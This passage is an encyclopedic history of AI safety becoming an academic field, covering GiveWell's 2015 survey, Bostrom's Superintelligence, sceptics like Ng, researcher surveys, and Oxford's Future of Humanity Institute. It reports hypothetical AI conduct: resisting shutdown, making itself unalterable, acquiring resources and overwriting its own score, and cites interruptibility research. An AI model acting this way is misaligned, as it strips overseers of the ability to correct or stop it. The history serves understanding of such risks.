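# How AI safety research entered universities: early institutions, funders and obstacles

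## AI safety before 2015 and what an academic field needs

AI safety is research meant to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious unintended harm. Until about 2015, most people who used the phrase were thinking of future systems far more capable than any that existed then. Some of them feared that such systems could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with making a system pursue what people actually want.

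Concern about AI safety is older than the research field. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published on it in 1960, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design machines cleverer than themselves, which then do the same. The earliest organisation in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000 and since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford followed in 2005.

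### The worry about badly specified goals

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, illustrates the worry with a paperclip factory whose owners give an AI system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. A system of modest ability would tune the machines and order the steel on time. A far more capable one could make more paperclips by buying up more steel, building more factories and stopping anyone from switching it off, since a system that is off makes no paperclips. In Bostrom's version, it eventually converts the Earth, and then much of the universe beyond, into paperclips. This happens because the goal left out everything else the owners cared about, and it requires no malice or fault in the system's reasoning.

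Hardly anyone expects that particular catastrophe. It illustrates a general point made by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) includes his statement of it. The survey was prepared by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. If the world is described by *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, a system that optimises this objective will often drive the remaining variables to extreme values, because their values don't count towards the objective. A system that maximises paperclips would ruin a river if doing so yielded one more paperclip. Russell compares the outcome to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

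A very capable system might model its owners' wishes accurately and still act on the objective they wrote. GiveWell warned that people commonly misread this concern as a fear that the machine would misunderstand its owners.

GiveWell listed several weaknesses in the argument. It assumes a system that works as an agent, predicting the consequences of possible actions, scoring them and taking the best. Engineers might build other kinds of powerful tools long before that, such as programs that only analyse papers and propose experiments. A system might also maximise its objective through a shortcut, such as overwriting its own score. Nobody knew when machines would match people, or how quickly they would then surpass them. GiveWell thought the stakes were large enough to justify preparing anyway, which left open who would do the work.

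### What makes a subject academic

A subject is an academic field when people can make an ordinary career in it. That requires paid posts whose holders are free to work on the subject, and grants that are offered every year whether or not a particular donor stays interested. It also requires doctoral students and supervisors who can judge their theses. Students and supervisors both need peer-reviewed journals and conferences that will accept their work, because hiring committees look there for evidence of ability. The field also needs courses, which bring in people who would otherwise never come across the subject.

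All of this depends on agreed problems, which are questions that specialists recognise as open and on which they can tell a good answer from a bad one. A subject whose researchers do not yet agree on its problems, methods or standards of success is called "pre-paradigmatic". Such a subject is hard to start because each thing a field needs depends on the others. A sensible supervisor hesitates to put a student on a topic with nowhere to publish, and nobody founds a journal until there are researchers to write for it.

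### The field in 2014

By these measures, AI safety in 2014 had a handful of paid positions, some money and very little else. GiveWell listed five small organisations and gave the latest income or budget figure it could find for each.

| Organisation | Setting | Income or budget |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | University of Oxford | About £700,000 (roughly $1 million) in 2013 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Independent nonprofit | $1,237,557 raised in 2014 |
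| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | University of Cambridge | No figure; new |
| Future of Life Institute | Volunteer-run nonprofit, Boston | No figure; new |
| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence | Stanford University | No figure; new |

Even this short list makes the field look larger than it was. The Oxford and Cambridge centres and the Future of Life Institute dealt with existential risks in general, so they spent only part of their time on AI. The Stanford study was set up to report every five years on all the effects of AI. Only MIRI was devoted entirely to research on safe advanced AI, and it was not part of any university.

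Funding was also unsteady. The income of MIRI, one of the two best-funded AI safety groups, fell slightly between 2013 and 2014 because one donor's gift of about $525,000 did not recur. That gift had made up about two fifths of a year's income.

GiveWell observed that the problem got very little attention from dedicated researchers, and that very little of that attention came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. In August 2015 GiveWell still listed as an open question whether a philanthropist could help by paying for doctoral and postdoctoral places. It mentioned no existing course in its survey, and it mentioned summer and winter schools for graduate students only among the projects for which the Future of Life Institute had just invited proposals.

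Early writing on AI safety was scattered. According to Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, most earlier writing on long-term AI risk had appeared in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications and found a significant increase from 2015 onwards. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still describes AI safety as a "nascent research community" that met in workshops and panels at the big AI conferences and had no independent conference.

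The field also lacked agreed problems. MIRI's research relied on mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy. Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and the Stanford doctoral student Jacob Steinhardt, favoured work much closer to ordinary machine learning. They wanted algorithms that learn people's values instead of having them written in by hand, and systems whose confidence in their predictions matches their accuracy. They also wanted systems to make decisions that people can understand and to keep performing well when circumstances change. A specialist in either programme would have struggled to review a paper from the other.

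Computer scientists did have a related speciality, verification, in which they prove that a program meets its specification. Verification helps with many kinds of failure, but not much with the paperclip factory, because the system there meets its specification exactly.

### What the AI profession had done itself

Leading AI researchers had given the question some attention. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, with Bart Selman of Cornell as co-chair. Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the profession's main scientific society. One subgroup of the panel considered the pace of progress and the possible loss of control, while others worked on nearer-term problems and on law and ethics. The panel conferred by email and telephone for some months, then met at Asilomar in California in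 February 2009.

The chairs intended a limited parallel with the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where molecular biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, whereas AI scientists were openly calling their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The subgroup of panelists that discussed these outcomes nevertheless shared a sense that more research would be valuable on ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could study how likely one was. But the subgroup also advised telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and turning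 attention to shorter-term challenges. A young researcher could have read the report as support for the topic and also as a good reason to work on something else.

Five years after the panel, Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that its members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, which Selman attributed mainly to machine perception finally beginning to work. For decades researchers had built methods for planning, search and reasoning that assumed something else would supply the machine with a picture of its surroundings, but nothing could yet do this. Once neural networks could recognise images and speech, all that earlier work became usable at once. Selman added that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching,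 but they had no consensus on what to do about it.

Horvitz (2014) then proposed a programme that would run for a century, explaining in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the project's founding memo, that the panel's questions were too many for a single meeting. He thought a university would be "the most stable and nurturing host". He approached Stanford early in 2014, and it accepted in June. A standing committee with rotating members appoints a study panel every five years to assess AI and its effects on society. An endowment pays for the project.

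An endowed programme at a leading university was more than anyone in the United States had yet secured for AI safety, though safety was only a small part of it. Horvitz sketched eighteen topics, including "Safety and autonomy" and "Loss of control of AI systems", and the rest ranged from privacy and warfare to neuroscience. He expected delays in putting useful AI to work to continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. He still wanted the fear of losing control studied, partly because research might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible.

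The first panel narrowed the scope further, to life in a typical North American city in 2030. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the seventeen members found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and judged machines with their own long-term goals unlikely in the near future. The tone had changed by the third report, ten years later. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists among its main points that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The five-yearly panels provide a record of how expert opinion changed, but they were never set up to train doctoral students or solve technical problems.

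### What *Superintelligence* changed

While Horvitz was making arrangements at Stanford, Bostrom finished the book that made the subject famous. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in 2014; the title refers to an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its argument rests mainly on two claims. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not have humane aims. The "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that systems with very different final goals would still have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Together, these claims make the paperclip story an example of a general prediction about powerful systems with carelessly chosen goals.

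Brundage reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*. He judged it by far the best work on these issues to date and thought it had refuted the view that people could go on ignoring the risks. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, and Musk soon gave $10 million for research. In November 2015 the *New Yorker* published a long profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015).

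Much of the expert criticism Brundage collected concerned how fast AI could improve. Bostrom models the growth rate of a system's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Past a "crossover point", the system itself supplies most of the effort, and growth could become very fast. The economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence is a name for many separate skills, so no single project could improve them all and leave the rest of the world behind. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably speeds its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, suggested that exponentially growing complexity might block further progress by machines and people alike.

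These are serious objections to a sudden explosion, but they don't address the problem of a badly specified goal, since a system that improves slowly can also pursue the wrong thing. Other critics missed that problem altogether. Russell complained that many contributors to an Edge.org debate about the book were answering arguments about machines that become conscious and turn evil. GiveWell agreed with him and found the case against preparing largely unconvincing, but it was not neutral, since it was a prospective funder and had advisers who already favoured the research.

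*Superintelligence* gave the would-be academic field a single rigorous statement of the problem that people could cite and criticize. It did less to establish a list of agreed research problems, and a computer scientist persuaded by the book could still have no idea what paper to write first. Brundage wrote that Bostrom pointed to many promising areas of research but had not worked out any of the better solutions in enough detail for anyone to implement them soon.

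## Why AI researchers and universities kept their distance in 2015

In 2015, computer scientists had reasons to avoid AI safety besides not knowing what paper to write first. The subject sounded like science fiction. Many researchers thought it was too early to study or doubted that anyone could study it, and some worried that talk of danger would damage AI research. Universities had almost no money for it and no obvious department to house it, and students who took it up could expect little help finding a job. The evidence for these obstacles is uneven. Surveys of hundreds of researchers document the doubts about timing, but the evidence that working on safety hurt careers comes mostly from a few people's recollections.

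### The reputation of the subject

Most people had met dangerous AI only in films. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), a post on the site Robohub, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told worried outsiders to relax and remarked that films had long played on the same fear. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) describes how such associations took the place of argument. Someone who associates AI with film dystopias will picture AI researchers as mad scientists, while a researcher who spends the day testing edge-detection programs will picture Bostrom as a technophobe who fears a robot uprising. Both can form an opinion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* without reading it. MIRI was a party to this dispute, though it found the same habit on both sides.

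Huw Price, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, thought systematically about the problem. In spring 2012 he was planning a centre for the study of existential risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees that some of their possible topics seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered.

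Price calls this difficulty a "reputation trap". Researchers outside a disreputable subject avoid it because working on it could damage their own reputations. Those already inside can't argue their way out because their colleagues discount their evidence, so the subject has difficulty gaining the respectable results that would restore its standing. His main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful heat at around room temperature. Two Swedish physicists with a theory about it reported that a journal had declined to send their paper to reviewers, and that even an archive for unreviewed papers had rejected it.

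Price concluded that ridicule can itself be dangerous. He told the University of Cambridge, for an article about the planned centre, that if a technology does carry a serious risk, it is "an additional danger" when sociological reasons keep that risk from being seriously investigated. His argument depends on one mistake being much worse than the other. Investigating a catastrophe that never comes wastes a few salaries, while ignoring one that does come could mean losing everything. Price borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who are not having a heart attack because missing a real one is so much worse, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

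Price doesn't put this as a formula, but it is easy to write as one. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cost *L*, and that research costing *c* has a chance *q* of preventing it. The research is worth paying for when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

If the research costs $10 million and the potential loss is $10 trillion, the research is worth its cost as long as *p* × *q* exceeds one in a million. Someone who laughs at the subject is treating *p* as zero, and would need to be extremely sure of that.

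### When ridicule is a reasonable filter

Scientists can't investigate every strange claim, and most strange claims are wrong. Price accepts that reputation traps are useful in ordinary science because they keep researchers on productive problems. Whether the traps reliably separate good ideas from bad ones is partly an empirical question, and Price used his own money to test it.

In 2011 Price bet a physicist friend a dinner on which of two improbable Italian announcements was more likely to hold up. Andrea Rossi, an engineer, said he had a working cold fusion reactor, and a team of well-regarded physicists had apparently measured neutrinos travelling faster than light. The friend backed the neutrinos because of who had measured them, but a loose fibre-optic cable had caused the result. Rossi did no better. His financial backers refused to pay him, he sued them and then withdrew the case,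 and a demonstration that Price attended in Stockholm left Price unimpressed. Price had made further bets on cold fusion, and in 2019 three physicists acting as judges decided them against him. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), a careful re-examination by a group of laboratories, found no sign of the effect.

On present evidence, the scientists who ridiculed cold fusion were right, although Price still expects the subject to become respectable. Laboratories had tried and failed to reproduce the original 1989 result, so a newcomer could take the profession's scorn as a rough summary of those failures. Ridicule is a tolerable way to filter ideas when they have failed tests and wrongly dismissing them would do little harm. The scorn for AI risk in 2015 met neither condition. The idea had not failed any test, and wrongly dismissing it would have done far more harm than wrongly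 dismissing cold fusion. The profession's own panel of 2008–09 had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion but had still wanted more research on controlling complex systems.

Price's position has a weakness, however, because it sets no obvious lower limit on how probable a danger must be to deserve attention. For cold fusion, he proposed taking the claim seriously at a probability of 5%. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that AI should meet a standard like that of commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident in ten million flights. Almost any doomsday story would pass a test that lenient, and Price himself had earlier wondered how to relax the filter without "opening the floodgates". The term *q* in the inequality partly addresses this problem, because the size of a danger is no reason to fund research if no research could reduce it. The more thoughtful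 sceptics of 2015 were mostly making an argument about *q*.

### Doubt that there was any science to do

Andrew Ng was among the best-known researchers who kept their distance. He had taught AI at Stanford, built AI systems at Google and then become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he accepted that some AI might "turn evil" in hundreds or thousands of years, but added, "I don't know how to productively work on that".

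Ng's reason was technical. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and offered machine translation as evidence. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the parallel text in existence, far more than anybody could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it, so people must learn in some other way. If future systems were going to work on unknown principles, a safety method designed for the systems of 2015 might not apply to them.

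Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and writer, similarly accused technologists of "premature mystery reduction" in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), meaning that they pretended to understand things nobody yet understood, such as how the brain represents thoughts. Rapid progress doesn't show that a goal is near if nobody knows how far away it is.

Jacob Steinhardt, the Stanford doctoral student who advised Open Philanthropy, believed there was work to do anyway. In an essay that GiveWell quotes at length, he pointed to a difference between facts and values that he expected to persist whatever algorithms came next. A system can detect that it has learned a false fact because its predictions go wrong, but it may never receive such a signal if it has learned the wrong values. Its designers cannot simply supply many correct examples, because people are often mistaken about what they value and the errors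 would be systematic. Steinhardt proposed studying what a program can reliably infer from such imperfect guidance, a mathematical question that researchers could start on at once.

Open Philanthropy found it "intuitively plausible" that success on problems like this would reduce the risk, but it also saw a substantial chance that other people would do the most important work later, when the dangers were easier to understand, making early efforts redundant. A prospective funder with good reason to be sympathetic therefore shared much of Ng's doubt, which suggests that the doubt was reasonable at the time. The case for that doubt has weakened since. Later systems did need new ideas, but they are still neural networks that learn from large amounts of data, so research on the networks of 2015 had more bearing on them than Ng's argument implied.

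### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng's argument about timing became much more famous. He told his interviewer that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might one day be crowded and polluted, he said, and people might be dying there, but nobody could usefully help them yet. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he used the comparison again at a conference in March 2016, this time about killer robots. In a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". Brooks similarly called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years", as quoted in *Human-level AI always 25 years away* (Wei, 2014).

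Comparing worries about AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars is reasonable if the problem is centuries away and waiting does no harm. Stuart Russell disputed the second assumption in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that the AI profession was already spending heavily to build more capable systems, so it resembled people planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

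Russell had made much the same case in November 2014, when the website Edge.org published Lanier's essay and invited replies. Eighteen people contributed, most of them scientists and technology writers. Lanier had argued that the danger lies in the "actuator", the part of a machine that acts on the physical world. If cheap drones can kill people, he argued, society needs to control the drones whether a program or a gang of teenagers directs them. That is sound advice about drones, but Russell was concerned with a capable decision-maker that has access to the internet and billions of screens, and could act through the people who read them.

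MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) takes up three of the other contributors.

- **Lee Smolin**, a physicist, thought that the worry rested on Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power. MIRI replied that neither it nor Bostrom relied on this, and that both expected human-level AI later than the leading AI scientists did.
- **Steven Pinker**, a psychologist, asked why an intelligent machine would want to depose its masters, since being clever is different from wanting something. MIRI replied that this is Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, and that instrumental convergence can make a machine dangerous without any lust for power.
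- **Kevin Kelly**, a technology writer, couldn't see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable. On MIRI's account it gains the assurance that its present goal will still have someone pursuing it tomorrow.

In the exchange with Pinker, the two sides agreed that intelligence doesn't bring a will to dominate, but disagreed about whether a system needs one to be dangerous. Pinker's remarks about male aggression aren't relevant to that question.

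Russell began with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The example shows only that confident denials can be wrong, and many have been right. More constructively, Russell suggested that AI researchers change their goal from building intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He compared this with fusion research, where containing the reaction is an ordinary part of the job and no separate profession exists to demand it.

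### What AI researchers said in surveys

Essays by famous people are a poor guide to what a profession thinks. For a paper published in 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups, including the hundred most-cited AI researchers and people at conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues at the AI Impacts project wrote to 1,634 people who had presented work at major AI conferences, and 352 replied. The blog Slate Star Codex compared the two surveys' results.

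| | Müller and Bostrom, everyone | Müller and Bostrom, top 100 | AI Impacts, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which human-level AI is as likely as not | 2040 | 2050 | 2062 or 2139, depending on the wording |
| Chance of an extremely good outcome | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 18% | 8% | 5% |

People who attend a conference on artificial general intelligence already take the idea seriously, so the top hundred are the better comparison with the 2016 group. The questions also differed, since Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, while Grace's team asked about machines that could do everything better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts also depended heavily on wording. The 2016 respondents gave even odds that machines could do "every task" by 2062, but when asked about every occupation,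 which is nearly the same thing, they put the date at 2139.

Grace's team also showed respondents a version of Russell's argument about badly specified goals. About 70% called it at least a moderately important problem, though only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. Their answers about priorities better explain why so few people worked on it. Asked how valuable it was to work on the problem *now*, 63% rated it below other problems in AI and about 8% rated it above them. Yet 47% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and only 11% wanted a lower one. The typical respondent thought the problem was real and deserved study, but saw better uses for an AI researcher's time. Roughly one in five people surveyed replied, and the subject was already more respectable in 2016 than in 2014, so AI researchers in 2014 may well have been less receptive than these results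 suggest.

Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, concluded that experts saw no threat from superintelligence. He had asked researchers when it would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which he described as beyond the foreseeable horizon. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that he had never asked about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. More than half of the top-hundred respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher. Etzioni conceded little on the substance, but his question couldn't support his conclusion, because a person can expect a danger in thirty years and want to start preparing now.

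Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

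AI has progressed faster than the sceptics expected. In 2016 the average survey respondent expected machines to take nearly fifty years to do original, high-level mathematics, but they were doing it within ten. "A few hundred years" now looks badly wrong as a reason for waiting, as does Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. His observation about learning has held up better, because today's systems translate very well but still need vastly more text than a person does. Faster progress also doesn't settle how dangerous the resulting systems will be. In an interview reported in SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), Ng still called talk of an existential threat vastly exaggerated.

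### Fear of what alarm would do

AI researchers also remembered losing funding in the past. In the cycle Lanier described, known as an "AI winter", people promise fully autonomous cars or machines that converse, the promises fail, and then funders withdraw, companies collapse and careers end. He blamed a mythology of godlike machines, which he thought doomsayers and enthusiasts shared. On this view, a warning about superintelligence is another inflated promise and leads to the same loss of funding.

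Others were more concerned about public fear. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, reportedly thought that people should discuss the long-term risk but not act on it yet, partly because the public already believed it to be greater than it was. The source is a reader's comment in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, so it is weak evidence of what he said. Etzioni complained in print about gloomy news coverage and argued that predictions of doom often left out AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell thought this argument was confused, because an engineer who studies how a reactor might melt down isn't denying that electricity is useful.

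Even supporters of AI safety research worried about regulation. In August 2015, GiveWell thought it would be premature to campaign for regulation, and considered whether funding research might unintentionally lead to it. It guessed that funding would instead make regulation less likely, because politicians would feel less need to step in if computer scientists were visibly attending to the risks. Russell had told Edge readers that nobody in the field was calling for limits on basic research.

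That reassurance didn't last. By 2023, as Price notes, many leading AI scientists had signed a public letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the question of extinction had reached the White House and Downing Street. Researchers who expected safety talk to end in politics were right, but the AI winter they also expected never came, and investment in AI grew enormously. Price also describes a newer version of the complaint. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. Unlike the argument from Mars, this one doesn't depend on a forecast, because time and money spent on a distant risk can't be spent on a present one. Price answered that sensible regulation has to cover both.

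### No money and no department

Researchers who overcame these doubts still needed funding in 2015. GiveWell's survey listed only Elon Musk under "Funders". The survey was quick and may have missed some, but several established funders would have been easy to find. Lack of money was clearly holding researchers back, because when Musk's gift funded an open competition that year, some 300 teams applied for about $100 million. The number of applicants is weaker evidence of interest in superintelligence, since the competition also covered unemployment, privacy and the law on self-driving cars.

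AI safety also did not fit within a single university department. It involves philosophy in deciding what a machine ought to value, computer science in getting a program to learn it, and law in working out who is liable when the program fails. Universities allot posts, teaching and doctoral places through departments, and each department judges candidates by its own standards. A philosophy faculty would want articles in philosophy journals, while a computer science department would want algorithms that beat earlier ones, so the person best suited to AI safety might look weak to both. This is an inference from how universities work. Few people recorded being turned down for this reason, though the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford later came into conflict with the philosophy faculty that housed it.

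### The risk to a young researcher

A professor with a permanent post can take up an odd interest at little risk to his career. Price held one of Cambridge's best-known chairs when he began writing about cold fusion, but a physicist still vetoed his essay after an editor had invited it for an anthology of Australian science writing. In 2017 he and his Cambridge colleagues held a workshop for researchers who felt that an unpopular subject had hurt their standing. The speakers included people who worked on AI risk, nanotechnology and the deliberate cooling of the climate. Price reports that they described their own experiences, but he gives no details. Because the organisers invited people who had such experiences, the workshop shows that some researchers were harmed, but not how many or how badly.

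In the 2016 survey, 63% of AI researchers thought safety a less valuable topic than others, including 22% who thought it *much* less valuable. As a rough estimate, a panel of three examiners drawn at random would include at least one of the 63% about 95% of the time, and at least one of the 22% slightly over half the time. Many examiners would still pass a thesis on a subject they considered less valuable. But a doctoral student must also satisfy a supervisor, several sets of anonymous reviewers and then a hiring committee, and would meet that opinion repeatedly.

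Some students took the risk anyway. When well-known researchers signed an open letter in January 2015 calling for work on making AI "robust and beneficial", Steinhardt and Nick Hay, a doctoral student at Berkeley, signed it too. Steinhardt limited his own risk by mostly recommending projects that were also useful for ordinary AI systems, such as learning from unreliable examples and making a program's decisions easier to understand. An examiner who thought superintelligence was nonsense could still have judged these projects as machine learning.

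## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005–2024

Researchers willing to accept the career risk of working on AI safety had very few universities to apply to. The oldest option was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005. It started with enough money for three years and ran until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* there, his colleagues published some early technical papers on AI safety, and its largest team left to become a separate organisation.

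Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who worked at the institute from January 2006 until it closed, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He warns that his account "will not be unbiased, nor complete". The journalist Tom Ough wrote about the institute as an outsider in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, published in the magazine Asterisk, and at greater length in a book chapter, *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). His account is not fully independent, because most of the people who spoke to him had worked at the institute, and Asterisk receives funding from Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest donor. Oxford has said very little. The record therefore favours the institute, and its staff's admissions of fault deserve more weight than their complaints about the faculty.

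### Martin's gift and the early years

James Martin had made a fortune in information technology and written more than a hundred books. Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Oxford, learned from a colleague, Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to fund research about the future at the university. Bostrom made his case to Oxford's development office. Staff liked to say that he won Martin over while sitting beside him at a dinner for donors, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for FHI.

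An ordinary academic funder would probably have turned Bostrom down, because such funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, and a clear target and disciplinary home. Sandberg concedes that FHI began with none of these. Martin could back the idea simply because he thought it important.

His money paid for only a few people. In the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, which other academics would recognise as good work in an established subject. The European Union funded the first major project, ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and dealt with the ethics of improving human abilities. The team tried to deliver what the EU had paid for while keeping some time for the questions it cared about. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, so job candidates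 also had to be recognisable to other academics as good researchers in an established subject.

Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have served the grants more than the institute's purpose. He quotes a comment from the early years that without unrestricted money, staff had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work, which private donors might then see as a reason not to give.

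Some of the early work showed that researchers could treat a strange subject rigorously. In *Probing the improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg examined assurances that particle accelerators would not destroy the planet. Suppose a physicist's argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument may itself contain a mistake, so the full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

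If one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and a flawed argument leaves even a one in ten thousand chance of disaster, the second term is one in ten million. That is a hundred times the physicist's figure, so the figure is much less reassuring than it looked. The same reasoning applies to any danger too rare to measure directly, and a reviewer could check it without having a view on whether the world will end.

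FHI also held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, and Bostrom co-edited a book with that title. AI was one of several dangers covered. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, spoke at the conference.

### Short contracts and few duties

Bostrom wanted his researchers to have as few distractions as possible. They didn't have to teach, and the pressure to publish in the usual journals eased as the institute's funding came with fewer restrictions. The institute held very few planning meetings. People worked out ideas on whiteboards that ran around the main room, where anyone passing could join in.

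The institute looked for neglected topics, tried to show that progress on them was possible, and attracted able people. It left each topic to others once research on it could sustain itself. Human enhancement was an early example. By about 2010 the debate over enhancement had settled into fixed positions, and most of the staff moved on to subjects they thought more urgent.

FHI's contracts lasted two or three years. Sandberg says a university can rarely dismiss anyone, so short contracts allowed Bostrom to take a chance on unusual candidates. FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. Sandberg thinks this selected for people who loved the work over people who wanted a career. It must also have put off good researchers who had families or a permanent job to give up, since very few posts at FHI offered a long-term career.

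### The turn to AI

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general. The chapter on AI kept growing because the problem of controlling a system that could improve itself was much deeper than he had expected, and the chapter eventually became *Superintelligence*. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts while writing its own papers.

The institute's other work also turned toward AI. It held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011. Attendees received an early manuscript of the book, and Demis Hassabis gave a talk about the newly founded AI company DeepMind. A second conference followed in December 2012. Stuart Russell gave the keynote address at a third, on the philosophy and theory of AI, in September 2013, more than a year before he answered the sceptics at Edge.org.

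These meetings brought philosophers and computer scientists together, but critics could still object that AI safety had no science in it. FHI responded by hiring people who could do technical work and sending their papers where AI researchers would review them. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. An early result, *Thinking inside the box* (2012) by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examined whether people could safely use a powerful AI that only answered questions. It appeared in a philosophy journal, but in 2015 and 2016 Armstrong co-wrote papers that appeared at AI conferences and their workshops.

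*Safely interruptible agents* (2016), which Armstrong wrote with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, turned a worry from Bostrom's book into a question about existing algorithms. Suppose, for example, that a warehouse robot earns a small reward for sorting boxes indoors and a larger one for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a worker stops the robot and carries it in, so it loses the larger reward. The robot may learn from this that going outside brings little reward, and stay indoors on dry days too. The worker meant only to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions changed what it learned about the task.

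Whether this happens depends on how the program learns. Many such programs keep an estimate *Q* of how much reward each action will eventually bring, and revise it after every step. Two standard methods revise it towards different targets:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s′*, *a*)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

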